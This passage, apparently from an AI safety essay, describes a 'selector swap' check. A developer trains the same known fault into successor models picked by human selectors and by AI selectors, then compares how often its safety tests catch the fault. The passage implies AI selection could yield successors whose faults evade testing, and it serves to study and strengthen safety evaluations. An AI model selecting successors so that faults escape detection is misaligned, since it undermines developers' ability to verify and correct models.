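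A developer could also use a selector swap to check its safety tests. It would train the same known fault into successors with human selectors and successors with AI selectors, then run its usual tests on both groups. If the tests detected the fault in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, a clean result would be weaker evidence that a model was free of the fault when an AI had done the selecting, and the developer would need to improve the tests before relying on them.
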